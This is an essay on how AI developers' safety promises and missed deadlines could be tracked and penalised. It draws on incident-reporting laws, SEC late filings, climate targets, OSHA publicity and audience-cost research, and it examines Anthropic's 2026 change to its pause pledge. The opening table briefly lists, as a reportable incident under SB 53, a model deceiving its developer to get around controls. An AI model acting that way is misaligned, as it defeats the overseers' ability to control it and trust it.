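| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | State officials, who will publish anonymous summaries from 2027 |
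| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm linked to a model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | None | Everyone |
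| OECD's common reporting framework | Events in which AI leads to harm, and hazards that plausibly could | None, because the framework is voluntary | Depends on who adopts it |

Volunteers and staff compile the public AI Incident Database, mostly from news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework in 2025 so that governments could record incidents in the same way.

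Failing to publish a promised document does not qualify under any of these schemes, because they cover only harm or the danger of harm. The OECD's category of hazards comes closest, since releasing an untested model is arguably a hazard. But a missing report does not show that the developer skipped the tests, and Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

SB 53 treats missing documents as violations, not incidents. It also supplies the missing date in one important case, because developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. If a large developer repeated Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in California today, the report would be late on the first day. The company could argue that a preview is testing, which the law does not count as deployment, but that would be hard to maintain for a product open to the public.

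The law doesn't require the company to announce that it is late. The Attorney General has to find out, or somebody has to complain. The law also doesn't cover voluntary pledges made outside the company's legal framework, such as the Seoul commitments or a date in a blog post.

Widening the incident rules to include broken promises seems a mistake. Those rules exist so that officials can respond quickly to danger, and a late document does not need an emergency response. Mixing the two would give officials more paperwork to sort through before they reached the urgent reports. Incident reports also go mostly to governments in confidence, for good reasons such as protecting security details, whereas a notice that a document is late contains no secrets and is useless unless the public can see it.

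### What a missed-commitment notice would contain

A public notice of a missed deadline could borrow a fixed time limit and a standard form from accident reports but use a separate channel. The form would need to give the promise in its original words, the due date, the number of days late, the reason, and a new date. It would also help to list what the company had published so far and any model it had released while the document was overdue.

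Here is how an outsider could have filled in the form for xAI on August 20, 2025.

| Field | Seoul commitment | xAI's own update |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France | Release an updated version of the draft within three months |
| Due date | February 10, 2025 | May 10, 2025 |
| Published by that date | A draft with placeholder thresholds | Nothing new |
| Days late | 191, or none if the draft counts | 102, or 92 if the three months began with the reissue |
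| Reason | No public explanation known | No public explanation known |
| New date | None announced | None announced |
| Released while overdue | Grok 4, among others | Grok 4 |

The form separates the two deadlines without any commentary, and it also shows that the first one is open to argument.

Companies will rarely volunteer such a notice, so somebody else would have to issue it. Britain's company registrar, Companies House, keeps a public register that shows when each company's accounts are due and marks them as overdue once the date has passed, without the company having to admit anything. A regulator or a watchdog could keep a similar register of AI safety promises, issue the notice the working day after a missed deadline, and invite the company to supply the reason and the new date. If the company declined, those fields would stay blank on the public notice.

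People would soon forget a single notice, so the register could issue others 30 and 90 days after the deadline. Each would be a new event, which a long delay otherwise lacks. On that schedule, xAI's missed May deadline would have led to notices in mid-May, on June 9 and on August 8, and reporters covering Grok 4's launch in July could have found an open entry in the register.

Under this scheme, a company could meet a deadline with a nearly empty document, and xAI's draft shows how easy that is. The register would therefore need to state in advance what counts as delivery. A safety framework might count only if it applies to the company's current models and contains actual thresholds. Someone would have to judge whether it does, but that is a much smaller task than grading the whole framework.

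Companies might also respond by making promises without dates. The register could list these separately, so that reporters could ask when a company intended to keep them. The notice should let companies explain a delay, since a company that delays a safety report for two weeks because a test result looked wrong is behaving well.

### The late-filing notice for company accounts

American companies with publicly traded shares already file a notice like this. A company that cannot submit its annual or quarterly report on time must file Form 12b-25 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, no later than one business day after the due date. It must explain in reasonable detail why the report is late, and say whether any other reports from the past year are missing and whether it expects its results to differ significantly from the year before. The SEC immediately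 publishes the form on its website.

In return, the company gets 15 more calendar days to file an annual report, or five more to file a quarterly one. If it files within that period, the law treats the report as on time. The extension gives companies an incentive to file the notice, and a voluntary scheme for AI promises would lack that incentive. The extension also sets a firm second deadline, and a company that misses it is plainly in default.

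Accounting researchers, including Eli Bartov and Yaniv Konchitchki, have found that share prices fall on average around late filings. Investors are probably reacting partly to the reason for the delay, since a company that cannot finish its accounts has often found a problem in them. The notice still matters, because every investor learns from it on the same day that there may be a problem.

The reasons companies give for a delay need checking, even when the law requires disclosure. In 2021 the SEC charged eight companies whose late-filing notices did not disclose that they expected to correct earlier accounts, which some investors would have considered the most important fact about the delay. The companies paid penalties of $25,000 or $50,000 each. AI developers filling in a voluntary form would presumably leave out the real reason more often.

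Investors have a particular reason to care about missing annual reports, as they do about reworded ones. They need the accounts to value the company, so a missing report is itself a warning. By contrast, hardly anyone outside the field is waiting for a safety framework.

### What happened to 1,041 climate targets

Corporate climate pledges are a closer match for AI safety promises than accounts are. Companies make them voluntarily and in public, they address harm that falls on everybody, and for years nobody was responsible for checking whether they were met. Jiang, Kim and Lu examined what happened when a large batch of these pledges came due at once in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025).

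They used data from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures from companies, and found 1,041 firms with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. Together the firms emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases directly in 2020, about 5% of the world's total. The researchers then looked for each firm's result, any press release it had issued about that result, and news coverage.

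| Outcome | Firms | Share | Issued a press release about it | Covered in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target counted as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before the final year without having met it. Some of those firms replaced it with a more ambitious target for a later date. But among the firms whose disappeared target was a fixed cut in total emissions, 63% would have missed it, judging by the emissions they reported. The pandemic does not explain the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

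Even the 88 firms that reported a failure said little about it elsewhere. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Of those 78 firms, 26 acknowledged in the report that they had fallen short, and only 16 used a word like "failed" or "missed". The three failures that reached the news were all at firms that had admitted them. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier summary of the same research, Lu, Kim and Jiang counted 14 successes in the news, compared with 48 in the published study. Both versions report only three failures in the news.

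The researchers then compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them, and on average found no significant penalty for missing. They looked at share prices and trading volumes when the results came out, environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage, and environmental scores from rating agencies. They also checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, whether people had forgiven failures because the targets were ambitious, and whether the pandemic had served as an excuse, but none of these explained the result. The one exception was that one rating agency, MSCI, gave lower environmental scores to firms that missed easy targets.

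By contrast, media sentiment and environmental scores improved significantly after firms announced their 2020 targets, although share prices did not move. The press also covered more firms when they set a target (89) than when it expired (51). So a firm could benefit from announcing a target and, on average, lose nothing detectable when it expired.

A missed deadline for an AI safety document is likely to follow the same course unless somebody changes the incentives. The sixteen companies at Seoul got publicity when two governments jointly announced the commitments, but no similar event marked the due date.

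Two cases in the study point the other way. Articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx put the missed environmental target in the headline. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These are anecdotes, because share prices can fall for many reasons over such a short period. They suggest that missing a target might hurt a company when people hear about it. They also suggest that the harm might fall unfairly on companies that admit failure, since these two were among the few that did.

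Jiang and colleagues propose fixed announcement dates for emissions results, modeled on corporate earnings dates. Journalists and investors would then know when to look and would notice if a company published nothing. The paper also calls for institutions that track outcomes, especially for targets that have disappeared. For AI, a common annual date for every developer to report on its promises would serve much of the purpose of individual notices. Reporters could cover a dozen companies in one article, and a company with nothing to report would stand out.

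### What a regulator's announcement adds

Nobody announced the failures in the climate study, but a well-known study of American workplaces shows what can happen when a government agency does announce them. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace-safety rules, began routinely issuing press releases about employers it had caught in serious violations. Each release named the employer and described the hazards and the fine, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA's director at the time, David Michaels, called this "regulation by shaming".

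OSHA issued a press release when a fine reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that rule as a natural experiment. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff were much like those fined just below it, except that their violations were more likely to be reported in the newspaper. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers could not aim to stay under it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterward at the two groups' neighbors in the same industry, whose managers were the most likely to read the story.

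OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, and the calculation has to allow for this. In the draft of the same study by Johnson (2017), a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by about 26 percentage points, and inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations at each nearby workplace in the industry. If the releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release is the second number divided by the first:

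0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The comparison workplaces averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of about 73% for workplaces within 5 kilometers of the one in the news. The effect was smaller farther away, at about 36% within 10 kilometers and around 30% out to 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson found no change in other industries. Serious accidents also fell, so it is unlikely that employers had merely become better at passing inspections.

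The most quoted estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the improvement it got from one press release. The 2017 draft estimated 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometers, and described that as a probable underestimate. By either estimate, publicity looks efficient for an agency that inspects less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

Johnson's study doesn't show that a regulator's announcement works better than a watchdog's, because every release in it came from the government. In both studies, press releases led to coverage. Newspaper articles about OSHA violations rose almost one for one with releases, and in the climate study, all twelve firms that issued a press release about meeting their target got press coverage. A watchdog can write a press release too, as the Midas Project did in February 2025.

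A regulator still has some advantages over a watchdog. OSHA's inspectors had been inside the building, so a newspaper could print their findings as fact, whereas it would treat an activist's claim as an allegation and ask the company to respond. This advantage is small for missed deadlines, because anyone can check whether a document exists. It would be larger where the company disputes that anything was due, as Google did, since a regulator could settle the due date, which a watchdog can only argue about. A regulator can also be relied on to report on every company under the same rule, while a small nonprofit has to choose its cases and may run out of money.

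Fear of fines seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Johnson found that employers improved at least as much on other rules as on the hazards described in the press releases, which suggests they weren't reading the releases mainly to learn what OSHA was cracking down on. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson then worked, OSHA's former director had heard from company lawyers that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. The school also gave the example of Starbucks, which dropped a flavorings supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations.

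The effect depended heavily on who could act on the news. Workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, but they need some bargaining power to use it. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) added that the effect was larger where local newspapers were healthy.

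As in the comparison with restaurant grades, the personal stake is missing for AI, since nobody fears an overdue safety framework the way a worker fears a missing guardrail. But AI companies have employees with a lot of bargaining power, because rivals compete hard to hire them, and many of those employees understand these documents. A notice of a missed deadline might do more by reaching a company's own researchers than by reaching its customers.

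## Do people punish a broken safety promise once they understand it?

Letter grades, change logs, tripwires and overdue notices can all help people see that a company has broken a promise. Whether the company then suffers depends partly on whether people blame it. Political scientists have studied blame for broken commitments since the 1990s, mostly by looking at presidents who threaten a foreign country and then do nothing.

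### What experiments on presidents found

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who publicly threatens force in an international crisis and then backs down faces punishment at home, in addition to losing whatever the two countries were arguing over. This punishment is called the audience cost. The prospect of it can help the leader, because an opponent who knows about it has a reason to believe the threat. A safety pledge could work the same way. If a company would lose customers by dropping a pause pledge, outsiders have a reason to believe it will keep the pledge.

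Audience costs, the public approval leaders lose by backing down, are hard to measure in real crises, so Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, surveyed Americans about a hypothetical crisis. Respondents read that a country had invaded its neighbor and that the president had either stayed out from the start or threatened to send troops and then not sent them. The president sent no troops in either version, so only the broken threat could explain a difference in approval. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had broken the threat, and 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The drop was especially clear among politically active citizens.

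Most AI safety pledges are promises of restraint, in which a company says what it will not train or release. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested the military equivalent, a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. They recruited 2,226 people online in 2014 and divided them into six groups. In two groups, the president explained the change by citing new information and the agreement of military experts.

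| What the president said | What the president did | Approval with no explanation | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who dropped a threat did 22 points worse than one who stayed out all along, and a president who broke a promise of restraint did 12 points worse than one who sent troops as threatened. Giving a reason eliminated both penalties. With a stated reason, the president who dropped a threat did 14 points better than one who had never made one, and the president who broke a promise of restraint did about as well as one who had kept a threat.

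Levy and colleagues got the idea of testing an explanation from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who had found something similar. In their 2012 experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who had never made a threat, but the gap could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty for backing down. A company can usually offer both, since it has its own test results and employs many of the experts.

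The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may be weaker than these figures suggest. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) reports a summer 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

Levy and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference, though they did not test it. A threat specifies what will trigger it, so the public can tell when the leader has failed to act. A bare promise to stay out has no conditions, and people may take it to mean "for now". If this explanation is right, the wording of a pause pledge matters. A pledge with a precise trigger would resemble the threat, which people punished leaders for breaking in both experiments, while a general promise to be careful would resemble the promise to stay out, where they were readier to forgive a breach.

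Loyalty does not seem to protect a leader completely from being punished for backing down. *Is There a Trump Effect* describes an experiment, run between the 2016 election and the inauguration, in which Republicans and Democrats penalized Donald Trump equally for an abandoned threat. The result suggests that a company with devoted users should not count on its popularity to protect it if it breaks a safety promise.

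### Why real audiences may be more forgiving

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for audience costs, the penalties a public imposes on a leader who backs down from a threat, and found hardly any. The crises included Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. In a few cases they found a small penalty, but the public had already wanted a tough policy before the leader made a threat. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

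Their explanation is that people care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. Someone who did not want a war is relieved when the troops stay home, even if the leader had threatened to send them. The same may be true of AI. People who use a model every day and see no danger in it will hardly mind if the developer drops a promise to pause, while people who fear the model will object to its release whatever the developer promised. If so, only the people in between would judge the company mainly on whether it kept its word.

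Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to bind themselves. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without naming them, and can later say that the event was not the kind they had meant. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex in the same way, arguing that its safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods.

The experiments and the history do not necessarily conflict. In an experiment, the researcher shows respondents the promise and the breach together and asks for an opinion, so everyone notices and understands the breach. Respondents also give up nothing by disapproving. In real life, many people miss the promise, and those who want to punish the breach may have to give something up to do it. The experiments are good evidence that people dislike a broken commitment when someone shows it to them, but much weaker evidence that they will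 act on that dislike.

### Election pledges

Election pledges are closer to company promises than military threats are, because they concern ordinary policy and voters hear many of them. Naurin, Soroka and Markwat ran two online experiments for *Asymmetric Accountability*, one with 13,000 respondents at the start of a government's term and one with 10,000 halfway through. Respondents saw real pledges and evaluated the government. Broken pledges often affected the evaluations more than kept ones. Keeping a pledge could reduce a government's overall support, because its opponents disliked the policy more than its supporters appreciated it.

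AI companies face the same problem. A company that broke a pledge to pause would disappoint safety advocates, who might not be its customers, and please everyone who wanted the model. Keeping the pledge would win the advocates' approval but might annoy customers by delaying a popular model.

In a separate experiment, Markwat asked people to choose between governments with different records. Participants cared considerably more about whether a policy matched their own preferences than about whether it kept an election pledge, which supports Snyder and Borghard's view that a policy's substance matters most.

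Voters also compare politicians with one another. Zsófia Papp's research in France, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland found that voters consistently penalize legislators who do worse than their peers, according to ELTE's *New Publication Asymmetric Accountability* (2026). If people judge companies the same way, a company is least likely to be punished for weakening a promise when its rivals have weakened it too. The four highest-scoring companies in the AI Safety Index have all done this.

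None of these experiments involved a company, so their results apply to AI companies only by analogy. A survey could easily adapt the military design. One group would read that a company had released a risky model and had never promised not to. A second would read that the company had promised to pause and then released the model anyway. A third would read the second story plus the company's explanation that its rivals were not pausing. The gap between the first two groups would measure the penalty for breaking the promise, and the gap between the second and third would show how much of that penalty this standard excuse removes.

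### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A real case similar to this experiment occurred on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The company had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready. The new policy contains no such general promise and commits Anthropic to delay only in particular situations, set out in an appendix.

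| Situation | Earlier policy | Policy from February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in "highly capable" models | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such models has strong safeguards | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay until it matches the rivals |
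| Rivals are going ahead without strong safeguards | Pause, unless it uses an escape clause | Keep existing protections, with no promise to delay |

"Highly capable" covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. The third situation is also the one Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

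The earlier policy was never as firm as it sounded, because it had an escape clause. According to GovAI, which researches AI governance, the 2023 version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said that if it did, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

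GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not follow. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. In a race with careless rivals, both policies could lead to the same outcome, but Anthropic would have had to invoke an escape clause under the old one. It no longer needs to, because the new policy contains no general pledge to maintain strong safeguards.

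Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought that a single developer could not achieve some of the stronger security measures. For example, protection against theft by the most capable governments now appears only in its recommendations to the whole industry.

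The experiments suggest that a reason like this should reduce people's disapproval, but competition was not new information. Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise, and it wrote the escape clause with them in mind. It also concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its expectations of government changed more. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that sufficient regulation does not look likely. GovAI replies that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

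### Who objected

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote that their first reaction to Anthropic's new policy was rather negative, but that they became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options in a race with careless rivals. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. Using the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred dropping the pledge, partly because the new policy also requires regular risk reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

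They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause draws scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but publishing a report that admits high risk and releasing the model anyway probably does not. They were less worried than other critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But if informed outsiders did not believe the pledge, it was already doing little to restrain the company.

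Other critics had believed the pledge. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few concrete examples of who had promised what to whom. GovAI partly agrees with the critics, saying that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

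The news reached people who do not follow AI policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened by reporting that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and the video game magazine PC Gamer used the word "ditches" in its headline. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn what a leader did. In this case the press reported the change but made the old promise sound stricter than it was. Semafor wrote that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be "certain" that the AI would be safe, when the promise was to keep risks acceptable.

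So the first three links of the chain held unusually well. Outsiders learned of the change the same day because Anthropic announced it, and reporters explained it in plain language.

### What each audience did next

Customers kept buying after the change. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's compilation of public reporting, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic changed the policy, and a company projection of $10.9 billion for the second. Both figures come from The Wall Street Journal, and neither is audited. They rule out a mass departure but not a small one. If customers who account for 2% of spending had left over the pledge, second-quarter revenue would have been $10.9 billion instead of about $11.1 billion, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference.

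Investors were even more enthusiastic. By the time Anthropic first filed for an IPO, it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup, at nearly $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's "Anthropic files for IPO". The offering on November 19 was the largest on record, and the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

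These investors had plenty of warning about AI in general. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, the document it must give investors before selling them shares, contains 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

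The prospectus is therefore consistent with the new policy, and investors who read that part knew that Anthropic no longer promised to pause. Those who cared only about returns may have valued the company more for that reason, since a pause would cost it revenue.

It is much harder to see from outside what the staff did, though they had better means of objecting than anybody else. The new policy lets them report violations anonymously, requires quarterly updates to the board on their reports, and says that Anthropic will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But these channels deal with violations of the policy, and an employee who objected to the change had no violation to report, because the people entitled to change the policy had changed it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the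 board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission.

Legislators and regulators were in a similar position. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which California's SB 53 does not cover. The change may still matter to future laws because, as GovAI notes, frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. If companies remove their firmest promises, a law that mainly requires them to follow their own documents will require less. The baseline standards recommended to California in November would address this problem.

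Anthropic's overall grade in the AI Safety Index also stayed at C+. Nothing that visibly happened to the company was clearly a penalty for dropping the pledge.

### The Pentagon dispute and the costs nobody can see

Anthropic did suffer one conspicuous punishment in 2026, for refusing to remove guardrails from its models. The Trump administration wanted them removed, and the Pentagon responded to the refusal by labeling the company a supply chain risk, Tom's Hardware reports. The dispute was under way when the new policy came out, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the two in its headline.

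The timing makes it very hard to tell how people reacted to the change in the pledge. Some people who might have criticized Anthropic over it were probably defending the company against the government, and some customers may have chosen Anthropic because it had stood up to the Pentagon. Others may have left because of the supply chain label. Revenue figures can't be used to separate these effects from each other or from the appeal of better models. The headline also encouraged readers to see the change as a surrender, but Anthropic gave a different reason, and the pledge covered when it would train and release models, not what the military could do with them.

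A penalty can also exist without anyone seeing it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) explains why some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. If the costs were large enough to observe, leaders would foresee them and never back down, so researchers mostly observe cases in which the leader expected little punishment. By the same logic, Anthropic may have dropped its pledge because it expected a small penalty, while another company may be keeping a promise, unnoticed by outsiders, because it expects a large one.

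The most plausible hidden consequence of a broken promise is a loss of trust in later ones. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, much of the public's disapproval came from a fear that other countries would no longer believe American threats and promises. GovAI predicts something similar for Anthropic, whose new safety goals rely even more on its reputation. Anthropic's public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is not binding, and the company says only that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Engadget reports that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of small steps, each with its own justification, leads somewhere the company would once have refused to go. Such a series would never produce the single obvious breach that audiences find easiest to punish.

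Neither possibility shows that Anthropic suffered a significant penalty. After nine months, the company had record revenue and a record share sale, so customers and investors probably did not penalize it enough to matter to it. In the emissions-target study, too, companies that missed their targets suffered no detectable penalty on average.

### Who could act on a clear breach now

Anthropic weakened its commitment before it had to pause, so its case shows how audiences respond to that kind of revision. They might respond differently to a plain violation, because several of them have powers they can use only when a company breaks the rule in force. The table shows what each audience could do about the four kinds of breach.

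| | State attorney general | EU AI Office | Large buyer | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | Can act if a law or the company's legal framework sets the date | Can act if the EU's rules set the date | Can complain, or leave | Can sue only if the company misled investors about it |
| Plain violation | Can seek a penalty if the promise is in the legal framework | Can investigate, and the Commission can fine | Can use its contract, or leave | Can sue if the company had told investors that it complied |
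| Disputed reading | Must show that its own reading is right | Can press the company for its reasoning | Can leave without proving anything | Has a weak case |
| Weakening revision | Can usually do little if the company publishes its reasons | Can object if the new text falls below the EU's requirements | Can leave | Has a weak case, unless the company hid the change |

State attorneys general are the most likely to act in public. California is using an unfair competition law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. That law could also apply to promises in a voluntary policy, if the state can show that they misled people.

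Unlike American officials, the EU AI Office can compare a company's framework with requirements the company did not write, so a developer cannot escape them by promising less. But the public may never learn what the Office finds.

Large buyers can act against an AI developer without a legal theory. The Pentagon's label shows how quickly they can do so, and also that they may use their power to demand fewer safeguards. But the Pentagon also depended on the developer. A defense official told Axios, in remarks that Engadget quotes, that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed the company's models. A bank or hospital that wanted to punish a broken safety promise would also depend on its developer, and would have much less influence. It would do better to write the promise into its contract before signing, so that it could demand compliance without switching suppliers.

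Shareholders gained a new way to sue in November. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, pointed out before the filing that the risk section of a prospectus carries legal liability, unlike a warning in an interview. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one it needed to include, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had told investors that it followed its safety policy when it did not, those investors could have a claim.

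Shareholders who sue would also need to have lost money. The law compensates buyers for a fall below the price they paid, or below the offering price if they paid more than that, and Anthropic's shares have mostly risen. Fortune (December 2026), in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", put them about 45% above the offering price on December 4. Investors who bought later in the market can sue under a different rule, but they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In both cases, courts tend to dismiss complaints about vague statements of good intention, so a loosely worded safety policy protects a company from shareholder lawsuits as well as from criticism.

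Shareholders cannot easily vote for a stricter policy either. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A shareholder's lawsuit would protect the shareholder rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of what could go wrong for anyone but investors, and he argues for a second prospectus on the risks to the public.

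Nonprofits have tried to fill that gap in court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026). They are asking a judge to decide whether the whole enterprise is too risky, not whether the companies broke their commitments. That is far harder to prove than a company's failure to run a test it had promised by a certain date.

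## Would closer scrutiny lead companies to promise less?

If customers, regulators or staff punished broken safety promises, a company could avoid the penalty by keeping its promises, making promises that are harder to break, or no longer making any.

Adam Zerner and Zach Stein-Perlman argued on an online forum about whether closer scrutiny would lead companies to promise less. After seeing the headline of Garrison Lovely's 2025 article about Anthropic, Zerner suggested that a watchdog keep a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety. Backpedaling would then hurt companies more, and they might put more effort into safety to avoid it.

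Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, replied that he already tracked such things but did not publicize them loudly. He thought a wall of shame would discourage companies from making promises substantial and precise enough to break. He also thought it would shame the wrong companies, because one that makes several real promises and breaks some of them is usually better than one that never makes any.

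Zerner then proposed a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing companies should do. A cell would be black if the company had never said it would do the thing, orange if it had said so, and green if it was doing it. A company would then always look better for promising than for staying silent. As Zerner described it, though, orange would cover both a promise that is not yet due and a broken one, so the table would need a fourth color to show a breach.

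Stein-Perlman called the table progress but objected that nearly all the promises were too weak or vague, and that companies had not standardized them, so a company could comply with its policy and still be unsafe. He thought watchdogs should worry less about compliance and more about whether a company was on track to be safe.

### When a higher penalty makes promises vaguer

An example with invented numbers shows when Stein-Perlman's first worry is justified. Suppose a company gains 10 points of goodwill from a firm promise, 7 from a vague one, and none from silence. With either promise, it has a 25% chance of failing to do what people expect. If it fails, outsiders can establish a breach 80% of the time when the promise was firm but only 20% when it was vague, because the company can dispute what a vague promise meant.

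Value of promising = reward − (chance of failing × chance of being caught × penalty)

A firm promise is therefore worth 10 − (0.20 × penalty) and a vague one 7 − (0.05 × penalty).

| Penalty if caught | Firm promise | Vague promise | No promise | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 0 | Firm |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Firm or vague |
| 40 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Vague |
| 160 | −22 | −1 | 0 | None |

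The firm promise earns 3 more points of goodwill, but it makes the company four times as likely to incur the penalty. Once the penalty passes 20, the added risk outweighs those points. Past 140, the company does best to make no promise.

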